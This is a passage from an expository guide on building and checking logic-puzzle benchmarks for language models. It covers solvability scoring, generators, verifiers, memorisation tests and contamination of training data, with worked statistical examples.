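A model that answers "solvable" gets credit only if it also supplies a valid solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked fourth on judging solvability alone, with 72.0% correct, but eleventh once it also had to produce solutions. Under this rule, a model can still score on unsolvable instances by answering "unsolvable" whenever it fails to find a solution. Pati and colleagues saw models give that answer when a solution did exist.

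Wrong "unsolvable" labels are also harder to catch than wrong "solvable" ones. When the solver labels an instance solvable, it outputs a solution that a separate program can check. But if it labels an instance unsolvable because someone encoded a rule too strictly, nothing in the saved data reveals the mistake. One safeguard is to build some instances backwards from a known solution and confirm that the solver never labels them unsolvable. Another is to have a second person write the rules for a different solver.

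When models improve, the designer can widen the parameter ranges and run the generator again. Frontier models scored between 72.6% and 87.6% on an easier release of MathConstraint, and between 18.5% and 66.9% on the main one. But part of that drop comes from selection, because the main release includes an instance only if at least one frontier model fails it, a rule much like the editing rule for unpuzzles.

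### Turning formulas into stories

Many puzzles can be written as logical formulas. In a satisfiability (SAT) problem, each variable is true or false, and the solver has to choose values that make every clause true. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. *SATBench* uses language models to turn such formulas into stories. Adding clauses makes the puzzles harder. The benchmark has 2,100 puzzles, and OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini got 65.0% of the hard unsolvable ones right, where guessing would get 50%.

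The risk is that translating the formula into a story changes the puzzle. Take three clauses about two party guests: Ana or Ben comes; if Ana comes, Ben comes; if Ben comes, Ana comes. The only solution is that both come. A language model might well write the first clause as "either Ana or Ben will come", which many readers take to mean only one of them. The puzzle then has no solution, but the stored answer is still that both come. A story can also drop a condition, or add one through common sense. If one variable means that Ana is in Paris at noon and another that she is in Rome at noon, the formula allows both to be true, but a reader will assume that they can't be.

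*SATBench* used both language models and solvers to check all its puzzles for consistency, and people validated a subset. These checks are worth copying, but a language model that translates a story back into a formula may misread an ambiguous phrase just as the writer did. The human check is therefore the most informative, and the number of stories checked matters. If people read 100 randomly chosen stories and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%. When a tested model ignores a condition, the designer should check that the story includes it before blaming the model.

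Fixed sentence templates avoid most of these problems. They sound stiff, but the designer has to check each template only once.

### The Knights and Knaves generator

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* generates puzzles about truthful knights and lying knaves from templates. The generator takes a seed, the number of people, and limits on the width and depth of each statement. For each person, it randomly picks a kind of statement. A simple statement says that somebody is lying or telling the truth. A compound statement puts "not" before another statement or joins statements with "and", "or", "if … then" or "if and only if". The generator draws again if a statement is invalid, such as a person claiming to be lying, or uninteresting, such as an "and" with the same statement on both sides.

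The solver tries every combination of knights and knaves, which means 32 combinations for five people and 256 for eight. A combination works if every knight's statement is true and every knave's is false. The generator keeps the puzzle only if exactly one combination works. One five-person example from the paper, with letters for the people, goes like this:

- A: D is lying and E is truthful.
- B: D is lying if and only if E is truthful.
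- C: E is truthful.
- D: A is truthful.
- E: C is truthful if and only if C is lying.

E's statement can't be true, so E is a knave. That makes C's and A's statements false, which in turn makes D's false. B's statement is also false, because D is lying but E isn't truthful. All five are knaves. The puzzle passes every automatic check, including the filter for dull statements, but E's statement contradicts itself, so E can be identified as a knave immediately. A designer should read a sample of the output even when all of it passes the checks.

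The paper also has a program called a perturber, which makes answer-changing edits automatically. It replaces one person's whole statement, or one simple part of it, and accepts the change only if the new puzzle has a different solution. The example shows why it has to solve the puzzle again each time:

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| In E's statement, "C is lying" becomes "B is lying" | All five are still knaves, so the old answer stands. |
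| In E's statement, "C is lying" becomes "C is truthful" | No combination works. |
| In B's statement, "E is truthful" becomes "E is lying" | B becomes a knight, and the others are still knaves. |

Only the last edit is usable. The researchers built the perturber to measure memorisation, and a later section covers those experiments.

### How often do puzzles repeat?

A generator can produce the same puzzle twice, or produce a test puzzle that also appears in a training set. The paper on memorisation estimates that there are about 10^24 different eight-person puzzles, and that about 30% of them, or 3 × 10^23, have a unique solution.

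If a generator draws from N equally likely puzzles, any two draws match with probability 1/N. Among n draws there are about n²/2 pairs, so the chance of at least one repeat is roughly n²/(2N), as long as this number is small. With N = 3 × 10^23, the chance is about 2 in a trillion for a million puzzles and reaches one half only after about 640 billion draws. The chance that two separate sets of n and m puzzles overlap is roughly nm/N, again when this number is small.

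The generator doesn't draw statements uniformly, however. It first picks a kind of statement and then fills in the details, and there are far fewer simple statements than compound ones. With eight people, there are 16 simple statements, 16 that start with "not", and 256 for each of the four ways to join two simple statements. Each person therefore has 1,056 possible statements, which gives 1,056^8, or about 1.5 × 10^24, combinations for all eight, in line with the paper's figure. But if the seven kinds of statement are equally likely, two in seven draws produce one of the 16 simple statements, so each simple statement comes up far more often than any particular compound one.

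To allow for this, the designer can replace 1/N with the actual probability that two draws match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the puzzles. By a rough calculation that ignores the uniqueness check, two statements match with a probability of about 1 in 149, and all eight statements in two puzzles match with a probability of about 1 in 2.4 × 10^17. This is several million times higher than 1/N. A million draws would still have only about a 2 in a million chance of containing a repeat, but a billion draws, which is conceivable for a training set, would probably contain one.

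For two people, the same count gives 72 statements per person and 5,184 puzzles, before the program removes invalid puzzles and those without a unique solution. Because the program draws some puzzles much more often than others, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 40 draws. The researchers released 1,000 training puzzles for every other group size but only 200 for two people, because there were too few combinations.

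The Witness puzzles show the same shortage. Stevens and colleagues drew each dimension evenly from 2 to 5, so one in 16 of the 15,000 test puzzles, or about 940, should be 2×2, but only 135 are. The random generator's rules allow at most 462 different 2×2 puzzles, and some of those are unsolvable.

These estimates count only exact copies. Eight people can swap places in 40,320 ways without changing the logic, so the number of distinct puzzles is smaller by about that factor. Converting puzzles to a standard form and removing duplicates eliminates copies within a benchmark, but it can't detect copies in a model's training data. The recurring crossword clues mentioned earlier show that overlap can be large when nobody compares the sets.

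### Storing difficulty and grading answers

SearchBench is a good model for what to save. Each instance has 14 fields, including the problem text, a best solution and its cost, and the inputs for the programs that check answers. Several fields describe difficulty:

- the number of moves in the best solution (median 14, maximum 46)
- the largest number of moves available from any position (median 12, maximum 132)
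- the number of variables needed to describe a position
- the time the reference solver took (median 0.07 seconds, maximum about 10 minutes)
- a difficulty score, which is comparable only within one problem type.

Borazjanizadeh and colleagues combine the first two into an upper bound on the size of the search. With b possible moves at each step and a solution of d moves, there are at most b^d sequences to try. This bound can be far too high because many sequences lead to the same position. The small letter-tile puzzle analysed earlier has only 480 reachable arrangements, but with four possible moves per step, the bound is already 1,024 at the fifth move. Solver time also has a limitation, because it depends on the solver and the computer. It makes sense to store several measures and check later which predicts the models' errors.

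SearchBench grades each answer at three levels. A solution is feasible if it breaks no rule, correct if it is feasible and reaches the goal, and optimal if it is correct and has the lowest possible cost. GPT-4's best set-up produced correct solutions for 57.1% of the instances but optimal ones for only 28.6%, a gap that a single pass mark would hide. Comparing the levels can also help explain why a model falls short. On pathfinding problems, GPT-4 often wrote a depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it goes before trying another, and this gave many correct solutions but fewer optimal ones.

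A verifier is usually better than a comparison with one stored answer, because many puzzles have several valid solutions. Under SearchBench's coin rule, for example, the coins 4, 6, 7 and 9 can be taken in the order 6, 4, 7, 9 or 7, 9, 6, 4, with the same tax. A comparison with one stored order would reject the other. A verifier can replay the solution, check each step against the rules, add up the cost and compare it with the stored minimum. Finding that minimum is slow, but the designer does it only once, when creating the instance.

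Checking submitted solutions with a verifier also exposes mistakes in the reference solver. If a model submits a legal solution that is better than the stored optimum, either the optimum or the verifier is wrong. The verifier should be a separate program that shares as little code as possible with the solver. MathConstraint's verifier doesn't fully meet this standard. It adds the model's answer to the original encoding as extra constraints and runs a solver again, which accepts any valid solution but repeats any mistake in the encoding.

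### Impossible puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a well-known Apple paper, shows what can go wrong when a check is skipped. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles of increasing size and reported that accuracy fell almost to zero beyond a certain point. In one puzzle, several actors, each with an agent, have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held two people for two or three pairs and three people for more.

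With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Lawsen (2025) pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus. The original experiments included such instances and counted every answer to them as a failure. Lawsen adds that models received zero for correctly recognising impossible puzzles, but gives no figures for how often models recognised them.

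The missing check would have taken almost no time. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, which makes 2^13 = 8,192 positions. A short program can go through all of them and show that no sequence of crossings gets everyone to the far bank.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the instances with six or more pairs because these would need a boat for four, which changes the puzzle's structure. They argue that the main finding stands because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. This defence is fair, since the three-pair puzzle is solvable. They also suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in training data. That doesn't explain the failures with three pairs and a boat for two, the classic size of the puzzle, which is traditionally told about jealous husbands. The new roles may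 have kept models from recalling the old solution, but the paper doesn't test this with a version about husbands.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable crossings. The model had little trouble with boats that held two, struggled with four and five pairs in a boat that held three, and reliably solved crossings with 100 pairs in a boat that held four. So the failure with three pairs was specific to some models.

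The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. In a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back. Repeating this brings everyone over in 197 trips without separating anyone from their agent. A boat for three doesn't allow this, so five pairs with that boat are much harder than 100 pairs with a boat for four. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, although the Apple paper calls the number of objects in a puzzle its complexity, as Lawrence Chan notes in his critique, *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*.

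### Did the models run out of space?

Lawsen's other main objection is that answers to the Tower of Hanoi soon become too long to write out. In this puzzle, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. An early version of the reply put the limit at six or seven disks because it wrongly assumed that models had to repeat the whole list of moves at each step. The corrected estimate of about 10 tokens per move allows 12 disks within 64,000 tokens, but most models failed before nine disks.

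Lawsen then argued that the models stop early to avoid long answers, citing an output in which one did so. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the errors come too soon for this to explain them. With eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. Cutting an answer short leaves it incomplete but doesn't introduce an illegal move. They could show this because their simulator records where each solution first fails, and any verifier for multi-step puzzles should do the same.

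Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the objection more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. This removed the problem of length, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. The exact point is uncertain because they ran ten trials per size.

Another explanation is that small errors add up. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would solve the eight-disk puzzle only 8% of the time, because a single mistake spoils the solution. This probably explains only some of the collapse. If the error rate were constant and the first mistake came around move 40, the model would fail the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, about half the time. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost perfectly, so it seems to make more errors per move on longer puzzles.

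When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi instead of a list of moves, the models did very well, but he ran too few trials for a firm result. The result is also weak evidence either way, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that the models had almost certainly seen in training.

Lawsen also found that the prompt for the Apple paper's block-stacking puzzle required the fewest moves, but the simulator accepted any solution. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding any solution, so a model that followed the instructions may have spent its effort minimizing moves for no credit. The prompt should always state the same requirements that the verifier checks.

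The Decoder later reported that Lawsen's paper was never a serious rebuttal, and *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* says that it started as a joke but makes some legitimate points. Anyone can check its point about the river crossings, so its origin doesn't matter there. On the evidence so far, the impossible instances were a real error, and the output limit explains little of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi.

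Chan also asked why researchers should judge a language model without the code interpreter that chatbots now include. Shojaee and colleagues answer that a model with this tool would solve the puzzles by running well-known algorithms, which would show nothing about its own reasoning. Both views are reasonable, and a benchmark can report scores with and without tools, as MathConstraint does. With a Python interpreter, GPT-5.5's score rose from 66.9% to 80.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 18.5% to 70.5%.

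## Testing whether a score still depends on memorised puzzles

Suppose a designer has 100 famous puzzles, an altered version of each, and a checked answer key for both sets. A model solves 85 of the originals and 60 of the altered versions. The designer first needs to know whether chance could explain the difference, and then whether memorisation caused it.

### Comparing the pairs

Each altered puzzle belongs to one original, so the designer can sort the pairs by result:

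| | Altered version solved | Altered version failed |
|---|---|---|
| Original solved | 55 | 30 |
| Original failed | 5 | 10 |

In 65 pairs the model solved both versions or neither, and these pairs give no information about which version it finds harder. If the alteration made no difference, the other 35 would split like coin tosses, with 17 or 18 on each side. Instead, the model lost 30 puzzles and gained 5. McNemar's test for paired results squares the difference between losses and gains and divides it by their sum:

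(30 − 5)² / (30 + 5) = 625 / 35 ≈ 17.9

Chance would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in 20, and a value this high about once in 40,000. The drop is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is less certain. The 95% confidence interval around the measured 25 points runs from about 14 to 36.

The same two scores, 85 and 60, could also come from 40 losses and 15 gains, which gives a test value of 11.4, or from 25 losses and no gains, which gives 25. A reader who knows only the scores therefore can't run the test. The formula is unreliable when few pairs differ, and the designer should then calculate the coin-toss probability directly. If five pairs differ, chance alone makes them all losses or all gains one time in 16.

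McNemar's test assumes one result per puzzle, but models often give different answers to the same question. Fascendini and colleagues asked each of nine models every riddle ten times, producing 5,400 responses. Treating these as 5,400 separate puzzles would greatly exaggerate the certainty, since there were only 30 pairs of riddles, so the researchers used a regression that gives each pair its own baseline difficulty. They also set a stricter threshold because they were testing nine models at once, and all nine drops still met that threshold. A designer who writes several variants of each puzzle needs a similar method.

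### Separating difficulty from familiarity

A real drop in score on the altered puzzles may mean that the model relied on memory, but it may also mean that the altered puzzles are harder. To separate the two causes, the designer needs unfamiliar puzzles as hard as the famous ones and has to alter them in the same way. For example, the designer could turn the chameleon puzzle into two puzzles about football fans, one with the original numbers (13, 15 and 17) and one with the edited numbers (15, 15 and 17).

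The table shows how to read some possible results, given that the model solved 85 famous puzzles and 60 altered ones.

| Unfamiliar puzzles solved | Same puzzles solved after the alteration | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 60 | The alteration makes puzzles harder, which explains the whole drop. |
| 60 | 60 | The alteration adds no difficulty, and the model did better on the originals because it knew them. |
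| 72 | 60 | Added difficulty explains 12 points and familiarity the other 13. |
| 75 | 75 | Familiarity raised the score on the originals by 10 points and lowered it on the altered versions by 15. |

The case in the last row is possible because a famous puzzle can mislead a model that partly recognises it. Results on the context-shifted puzzles in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* suggest that this happens.

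Comparing two drops takes more data than measuring one. With 100 puzzles in each set and a similar spread of results, the margin of error on the difference between the drops is about 15 points, so the 13 points in the third row could be due to chance. Halving that margin would take about four times as many puzzles.

The comparison also depends on how well the designer matches the difficulty of the original and altered puzzles. A solver's count of decisions can be a misleading measure of difficulty, as it was for the Minesweeper puzzles with clusters in HardcoreLogic. People who don't know the puzzles are a better check. Fascendini and colleagues discarded eight answers from participants who had seen a riddle before. People did better on the altered riddles, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain the models' lower scores. Some puzzles may still be easy for people and hard for models for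 reasons unrelated to memory.

A completion test, like the one in the riddle study, checks directly for memorisation. Models in that study could continue up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. A successful completion is strong evidence of memorisation, but the test detects only memorised wording. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of each of a set of school mathematics problems it had trained on. With 16 attempts per problem, it reached the correct answer for 39.8% of them. When they reworded the problems, the figure fell to 17.6%. A completion test can therefore miss a model that trained on reworded versions of the test problems.

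### The Knights and Knaves memorisation score

The researchers behind *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* wanted a single number for how much a model's success depends on memorised puzzles. They define their memorisation score as

(puzzles solved − puzzles still solved after a local change) / all puzzles

A local change is a small edit to a puzzle that keeps the solving principle and roughly the same difficulty. If a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles and still solves 50 of those after the change, its memorisation score is (80 − 50) / 100 = 0.30. This equals its accuracy, 0.80, multiplied by the share of solved puzzles that it fails after the change, 0.375.

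A low score can mean that a model relies little on memorised puzzles or that it solves few puzzles. A model that solves only five out of 100 puzzles can't score above 0.05, however much it has memorised, so the score is useful only alongside the model's accuracy.

The score also ignores gains, which makes it sensitive to luck. Suppose a model has memorised none of the puzzles and has a 60% chance of solving any one, altered or not. It would solve about 60 of 100 originals but only about 36 of those again after the change, for a memorisation score of 0.24. McNemar's test avoids this error because it compares losses with gains, and the model would also gain about 24 puzzles. Anyone using the score should therefore compare it with the score on puzzles that the model can't have memorised.

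The researchers could make that comparison because they did the training themselves. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, on puzzles from their Knights and Knaves generator, one group size at a time, and kept separate puzzles for testing. They trained some versions on the answers alone and others on worked solutions.

GPT-4o mini solved nearly 100% of its training puzzles, and Llama 3 8B solved nearly 100% of the easier ones. But on eight-person training puzzles, memorisation scores were around 0.5, so the models failed about half of the puzzles after a local change. Scores were generally lower on the test puzzles, as expected if they measure memory. They were also lower for changes of wording, such as unusual names or reordered statements, than for changes to the logic, so the models had evidently stored more than exact text.

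The one exception was a change of wording that made knights liars and knaves truth-tellers. The models then got almost every puzzle wrong, and Llama 3 8B's score rose to about 0.8. The researchers suggest that the models associate knights with honesty. If so, the score here reflects that association and is weak evidence of whether the model had memorised particular puzzles.

### Models that memorise and learn at the same time

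The same training improved the models on puzzles they had never seen. Training on one group size generally raised accuracy on the others. In the most striking case, GPT-4o mini went from solving almost none of the unseen eight-person puzzles to solving 52% after training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with no worked solutions.

The memorisation score can rise even as a model becomes more robust. Suppose that early in training a model solves 20 of 100 puzzles, but only 4 of those 20 after a local change. It has lost 16 puzzles, which gives a score of 0.16 and means it lost 80% of what it had solved. Later it solves all 100, and 50 of them after the change. The score has risen to 0.50, but the share lost has fallen to 50%. Llama 3 8B followed this pattern, with its score rising while the share lost fell.

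Two further experiments tested whether the models had learned a method:

- The researchers gave every training puzzle a wrong answer, and Llama 3 8B still improved on unseen puzzles. Recalling wrong answers can't produce right ones. But most of the wrong answers misidentified only some of the people, so the model could have learned from the correct parts. GPT-4o mini did not improve when every answer was wrong, although it did when at least half were right.
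- They trained a simple classifier to tell true statements about a puzzle from false ones, using the model's internal activity. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B it was almost always right. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they scored the classifier on the same 400 statements they had fitted it to. The comparison with the model before training is more informative, since the classifier did much worse there.

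The improvement on unseen puzzles is the best evidence that a model can both memorise and reason. It can recall the answer to one puzzle and work out the next, and training on the same examples can strengthen both abilities. The researchers found no simple rule for telling the two kinds of success apart. They tried to predict, from a puzzle's text and the model's response, which solved puzzles the model would still solve after a local change. Their predictions scored 0.63 for the GPT-4o mini trained on answers alone and 0.79 for the one trained on worked solutions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

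A high memorisation score on a published benchmark is therefore a reason to distrust the model's score on that benchmark, but it doesn't show that the model can't reason. The designer has to test the model on fresh puzzles to find out how well it reasons.

### Cutting off the written reasoning

A strong reasoning model may solve both the original and the altered puzzle, even if it has memorised the original. Both scores are then near 100%, and comparing them does not reveal the memorisation. Lan and colleagues therefore prevent the model from writing out any reasoning. A model that has memorised the answer should still do well on the original, while one that needs to work it out should do badly on both versions.

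In one test, researchers compare a model's answers to original problems with its answers to reworded versions that have new numbers, without letting it write out its reasoning. For an open model, they begin the response with "The final answer is", so that the model can only fill in the answer. For a closed model, they add an instruction to give only the answer. In one original problem, a stack of six books is 12 inches thick with 80 pages to the inch, so each book has 160 pages on average. In the reworded version, five notebooks make a 15-inch stack with 90 pages to the inch, so each has 270 pages on average.

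A model may be able to do some arithmetic without writing it down, so the researchers use the version with new numbers as a baseline. If the model does equally well on both versions, they credit it with that ability, but if it does significantly better on the original, they conclude that it has stored answers.

They tried this on two mathematics models from 2024 whose developers had reported training them on MATH, a set of competition problems. As a control, they used GSM1K, a set of school problems published after the models' training data ended. The table gives the percentage of problems the models answered correctly without writing out their reasoning.

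| Model and problems | Original | Reworded, same numbers | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math on MATH | 37.3 | 30.0 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math on MATH | 49.3 | 43.1 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math on GSM1K | 16.0 | – | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math on GSM1K | 23.3 | – | 22.2 |

The models did much better on problems from their training data, even after rewording, and about equally well on both versions of the control problems. Letting the models write out their reasoning hid this effect. When Qwen2.5-Math could do so, it scored 95.8% on school problems it had trained on and 96.2% on the same problems with new numbers.

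Lan and colleagues turn each comparison into a "contamination confidence". They first calculate a p-value, the probability that chance would produce a gap at least this large if there were no contamination. They use McNemar's test for right and wrong answers. For p below about 0.37, they then calculate

B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p), and confidence = B / (B + 1)

For larger p, the confidence is 0.5, which means no evidence. A p-value of 0.05 gives B ≈ 2.5 and a confidence of 0.71. This is an upper limit on the probability of contamination, assuming even odds beforehand, so it doesn't mean that contamination is 71% likely.

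The confidence also depends heavily on the number of problems. After the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math on reworded copies of a benchmark, it scored 28% on 50 original problems and 18% on the renumbered ones, for a confidence of only 0.58. The same scores on 100 problems gave 0.79, and a gap of about eight points on 500 problems gave 0.999. This test could easily miss contamination in the many puzzle benchmarks that have fewer than 200 items.

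Among closed models, GPT-4o scored 38.0% on a selection of MATH problems and 32.9% on the same problems with new numbers, which gave a confidence of 0.98. For GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, the gap was two points and the confidence was 0.55. The researchers say they don't know the reason for the difference.

The method assumes that the new numbers are no harder. Five students compared 100 pairs of original and renumbered problems from each of two benchmarks, and judged the problems equally difficult in 93 and 94 pairs. The nearly equal scores with written reasoning also suggest that difficulty is similar, although scores of 96% leave little room for a difference. But problem writers often choose numbers that work out neatly, so the new numbers may be harder, especially for a solver who has to answer immediately. The best evidence against this is that the same renumbering caused no clear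 drop on GSM1K. This evidence is weaker for competition problems, which are harder and more varied.

The test also can't rule out stored methods, because it is designed to find stored answers. A model that has practised a type of problem enough to solve it immediately with any numbers will do equally well on both versions and pass. Lan and colleagues consider this the right outcome, because such a model has learned to solve the problem. Their method of changing numbers suits mathematics, but a puzzle designer could use new puzzles from a generator for the comparison.

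Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, also tested models without written reasoning and reached a more favourable conclusion. They took school mathematics problems that three open models had solved without written reasoning at least once in ten attempts, then changed one number in each. In English, the models still gave the old answer to 27–32% of the problems, compared with 16–25% when they could reason in writing. About 10% of the edits had mistakenly left the correct answer unchanged, so the true rates are lower.

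Liu and colleagues interpret this as partial memorisation combined with internal reasoning. Memorisation is well supported, but internal reasoning is less certain because they counted how often the models gave the old answer and did not report how often they gave the correct new one. A model that no longer gives the old answer may still be wrong. Their second test is better evidence for internal reasoning. When they reworded the problems but kept the numbers, the models still solved 70–86% of them in English without writing out any reasoning. But a model could also do this by recalling memorised answers, if its recall did not depend on the exact wording, as the results for reworded MATH problems show.

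### Is mapping onto a known puzzle a kind of reasoning?

In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) argue that the choice between memorising and reasoning leaves out a common strategy, in which a solver recognises a new puzzle as a version of a known one, translates it, and applies the known solution. They call this reduction, a term from computer science, and treat memorisation as the special case in which the two puzzles are identical. People also solve many problems this way.

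Their main example is the Muddy Children puzzle. Ann and Ben can see each other's foreheads but not their own, and their father announces that at least one of them is muddy. If Ann saw that Ben was clean, she would know at once that she was muddy. Suppose instead that she sees he is muddy, and both say they don't know whether they are muddy. Ben would have known if Ann were clean, so in the second round Ann can conclude that she is muddy, and Ben can do the same.

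With more children, the argument becomes a counting rule. If a child sees three others with muddy foreheads, and after three rounds those three still don't know they are muddy, the child must be muddy too. Someone who knows this rule can answer by counting, without thinking through what each child knows.

Gabay and colleagues made three versions of the puzzle, each with ten participants. The first is the classic puzzle. In the second, gymnasts know who else has reached an Olympic final but not whether they have. The model plays one of the gymnasts, sometimes under a misleading name, such as that of a famous gymnast who has failed to qualify. In the third, each gymnast knows only some of the other results, according to a random table, and the coach announces the largest possible number of finalists instead of the smallest.

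The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy and how often the researchers found signs of reduction in its written reasoning, based on 100 samples per version.

| Version | Accuracy | Samples with reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Muddy children | 97.6% | 62% |
| Gymnasts who know all other results | 96.7% | 54% |
| Gymnasts who know some results | 66.8% | 15% |

The second row is hard to explain as recall of a stored answer. The story and names are new, and the 1,320 puzzles vary the announcement, the round and the number of finalists, so the model has to match gymnasts to children and put the right numbers into the rule. This supports the argument that "memorisation" is too crude a word for what the model does.

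The researchers conclude from the third version that the model struggles once it has to reason about what the others know. They argue that all three versions have the same underlying logic, so a model that truly reasoned about knowledge should do equally well on each. But the third version has the difficulty problem described above. If at most two of ten gymnasts qualified, there are 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 possible sets of finalists. Without a counting rule, a solver may have to consider what each of the ten gymnasts would know in each case, which is up to 560 checks per round. The model could understand the logic and still make a mistake. A version with three gymnasts and partial information would help, because it removes the familiar rule but keeps the work short.

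A revised version of the paper separates the effect of the story from that of the structure. It uses several classic and new stories, each with full and partial information, and asks only about the round in which the answer first becomes clear. It reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed and wrong answers. With full information, GPT-5 scored 1.00 on both kinds of story. With partial information, it scored 0.34 on the classic stories and 0.56 on the new ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern, with 0.50 and 0.60. The new stories did not lower these two models' scores, and seem to have raised them when the usual rule no longer applied. One explanation is that the classic stories led the models to apply the rule anyway, although the smaller GPT-5 nano did worse on the new stories.

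A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than its scores. Gabay and colleagues acknowledge that a model can mention a classic puzzle and then work through the new one step by step, or use the language of formal logic while following a familiar pattern.

Their account predicts different failures from the usual view that score drops show memorisation. A model that stores answers should fail when the names change, as many of the 2024 models did on disguised Blocksworld. A model that relies on reduction should cope with new names but fail when the structure changes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fits that description here. In the edited famous puzzles, models often recognised the old puzzle and didn't check that its solution still applied, which could be either recall or a faulty reduction.

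A carefully chosen edit can show whether a model has recalled a puzzle's answer or reused its method. In the original locker puzzle, 100 people walk past 100 lockers and leave 10 open. If an edited version has 400 lockers and only the first two people walk past, the correct answer is 200. A model that recalls the famous answer will give 10, while one that applies the old method to the new number of lockers will give 20, because there are 20 perfect squares up to 400. If the edit kept 100 lockers, both mistakes would give 10, so the designer couldn't distinguish them.

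Whether correctly reducing a modified puzzle to a known one counts as reasoning depends on what the benchmark is for. Recognising a known structure is a legitimate way to solve problems that look unfamiliar, and people get credit for it, but it undermines the claim that the benchmark requires new reasoning.

### What a benchmark paper should report

*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) is a useful example of how to state what a result leaves open. The paper removed examples from 53 UK Linguistics Olympiad puzzles and found that models gave answers they could not have derived from what remained. It says that the models may have recalled the published answers or guessed based on widely spoken languages, and that its experiment can't separate these explanations. It also releases the altered puzzles, the prompts and the verdicts on each model's answers.

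For a claim about memorisation to be checkable, a paper should report:

- whether the claim concerns stored answers, stored methods or a familiar format
- the four counts in the paired table for each model, or the result on every puzzle
- the number of attempts per puzzle, the reasoning settings and the token limit
- how many wrong answers match the old answer, and how many match the old method applied to the new puzzle
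- how people who didn't know the puzzles, or models given unfamiliar puzzles of the same kind, did before and after the alteration
- how many altered puzzles the authors discarded, and whether any model's answers influenced the choice
- which other explanations the experiment can't rule out.

For the 100 pairs at the start of this section, a paper might report that the model solved only the original in 30 pairs and only the altered version in 5, and that in 22 of those 30 pairs it gave the famous answer to the altered version. The paper might also report that people new to the puzzles solved 70% of the originals and 72% of the altered versions. A reader could then recompute the test, see that the alteration had not made the puzzles harder for people, and look up the eight errors that recall of the famous answer doesn't explain.

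## How altered puzzles enter training data, and what authors can do

An altered puzzle stays new only until a developer trains a model on it. The developer's data may contain a copy of the published test or a reworded version that filters miss, or the developer may use the benchmark's generator to make training puzzles. Authors can guard against each, but the strongest protections make a benchmark harder for other people to check.

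### ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's training data

A program generated the 1,000 logic-grid puzzles in ZebraLogic, so they were probably new when they appeared. But the published set was fixed, and Spiesberger and colleagues later found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles, with solutions, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The share was about 70% for grids of 4×4 and larger. Olmo 3's developers had screened their data for test items and reported the model's ZebraLogic score. They have since corrected the error.

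How much the leak helped is unclear. Olmo 3 scored 18% on ZebraLogic after training on example answers, 28.4% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no ZebraLogic puzzles in the answer pairs, so they credit the first rise to better reasoning. They think the last 4.5 points probably came from the leaked puzzles. If so, accuracy on the leaked half rose by about nine points. But reinforcement learning also covered many other tasks, which may have contributed to the gain. Comparing leaked and unleaked puzzles of the same size, before and after that stage, would show the leak's effect more clearly.

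Exact copies can raise scores. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on web text with varying numbers of copies of the MATH test set, and scores rose with the number of copies.

A developer can remove leaked test items with little effort by searching the training data for each item and deleting the matches. But the developer has to do this at every stage of training, and outsiders can seldom check whether it was done. The ZebraLogic leak was discovered because Olmo 3's training data is open, so it is not evidence that Olmo 3 is more contaminated than closed models.

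### Reworded copies that pass the filters

Filters typically look for shared runs of text. GPT-3's developers looked for runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's for runs of 50 characters. Neither filter would match the clues of the three-house puzzle described earlier, in which the Norwegian became a baker, because the longest run they share with the original clues is "lives immediately to the right of the", which has seven words and about 40 characters.

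Spiesberger and colleagues tried seven filters on pairs of training and test items that they had identified as semantic duplicates. For CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all seven together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, all seven together removed 0.6%.

These figures come from programming problems and may not apply to puzzles. The same search found only a few reworded copies of ZebraLogic and none of MuSR, the benchmark of reasoning over stories. The filters would probably miss reworded puzzles too, but there is little evidence so far that Olmo 3's data contains many of them.

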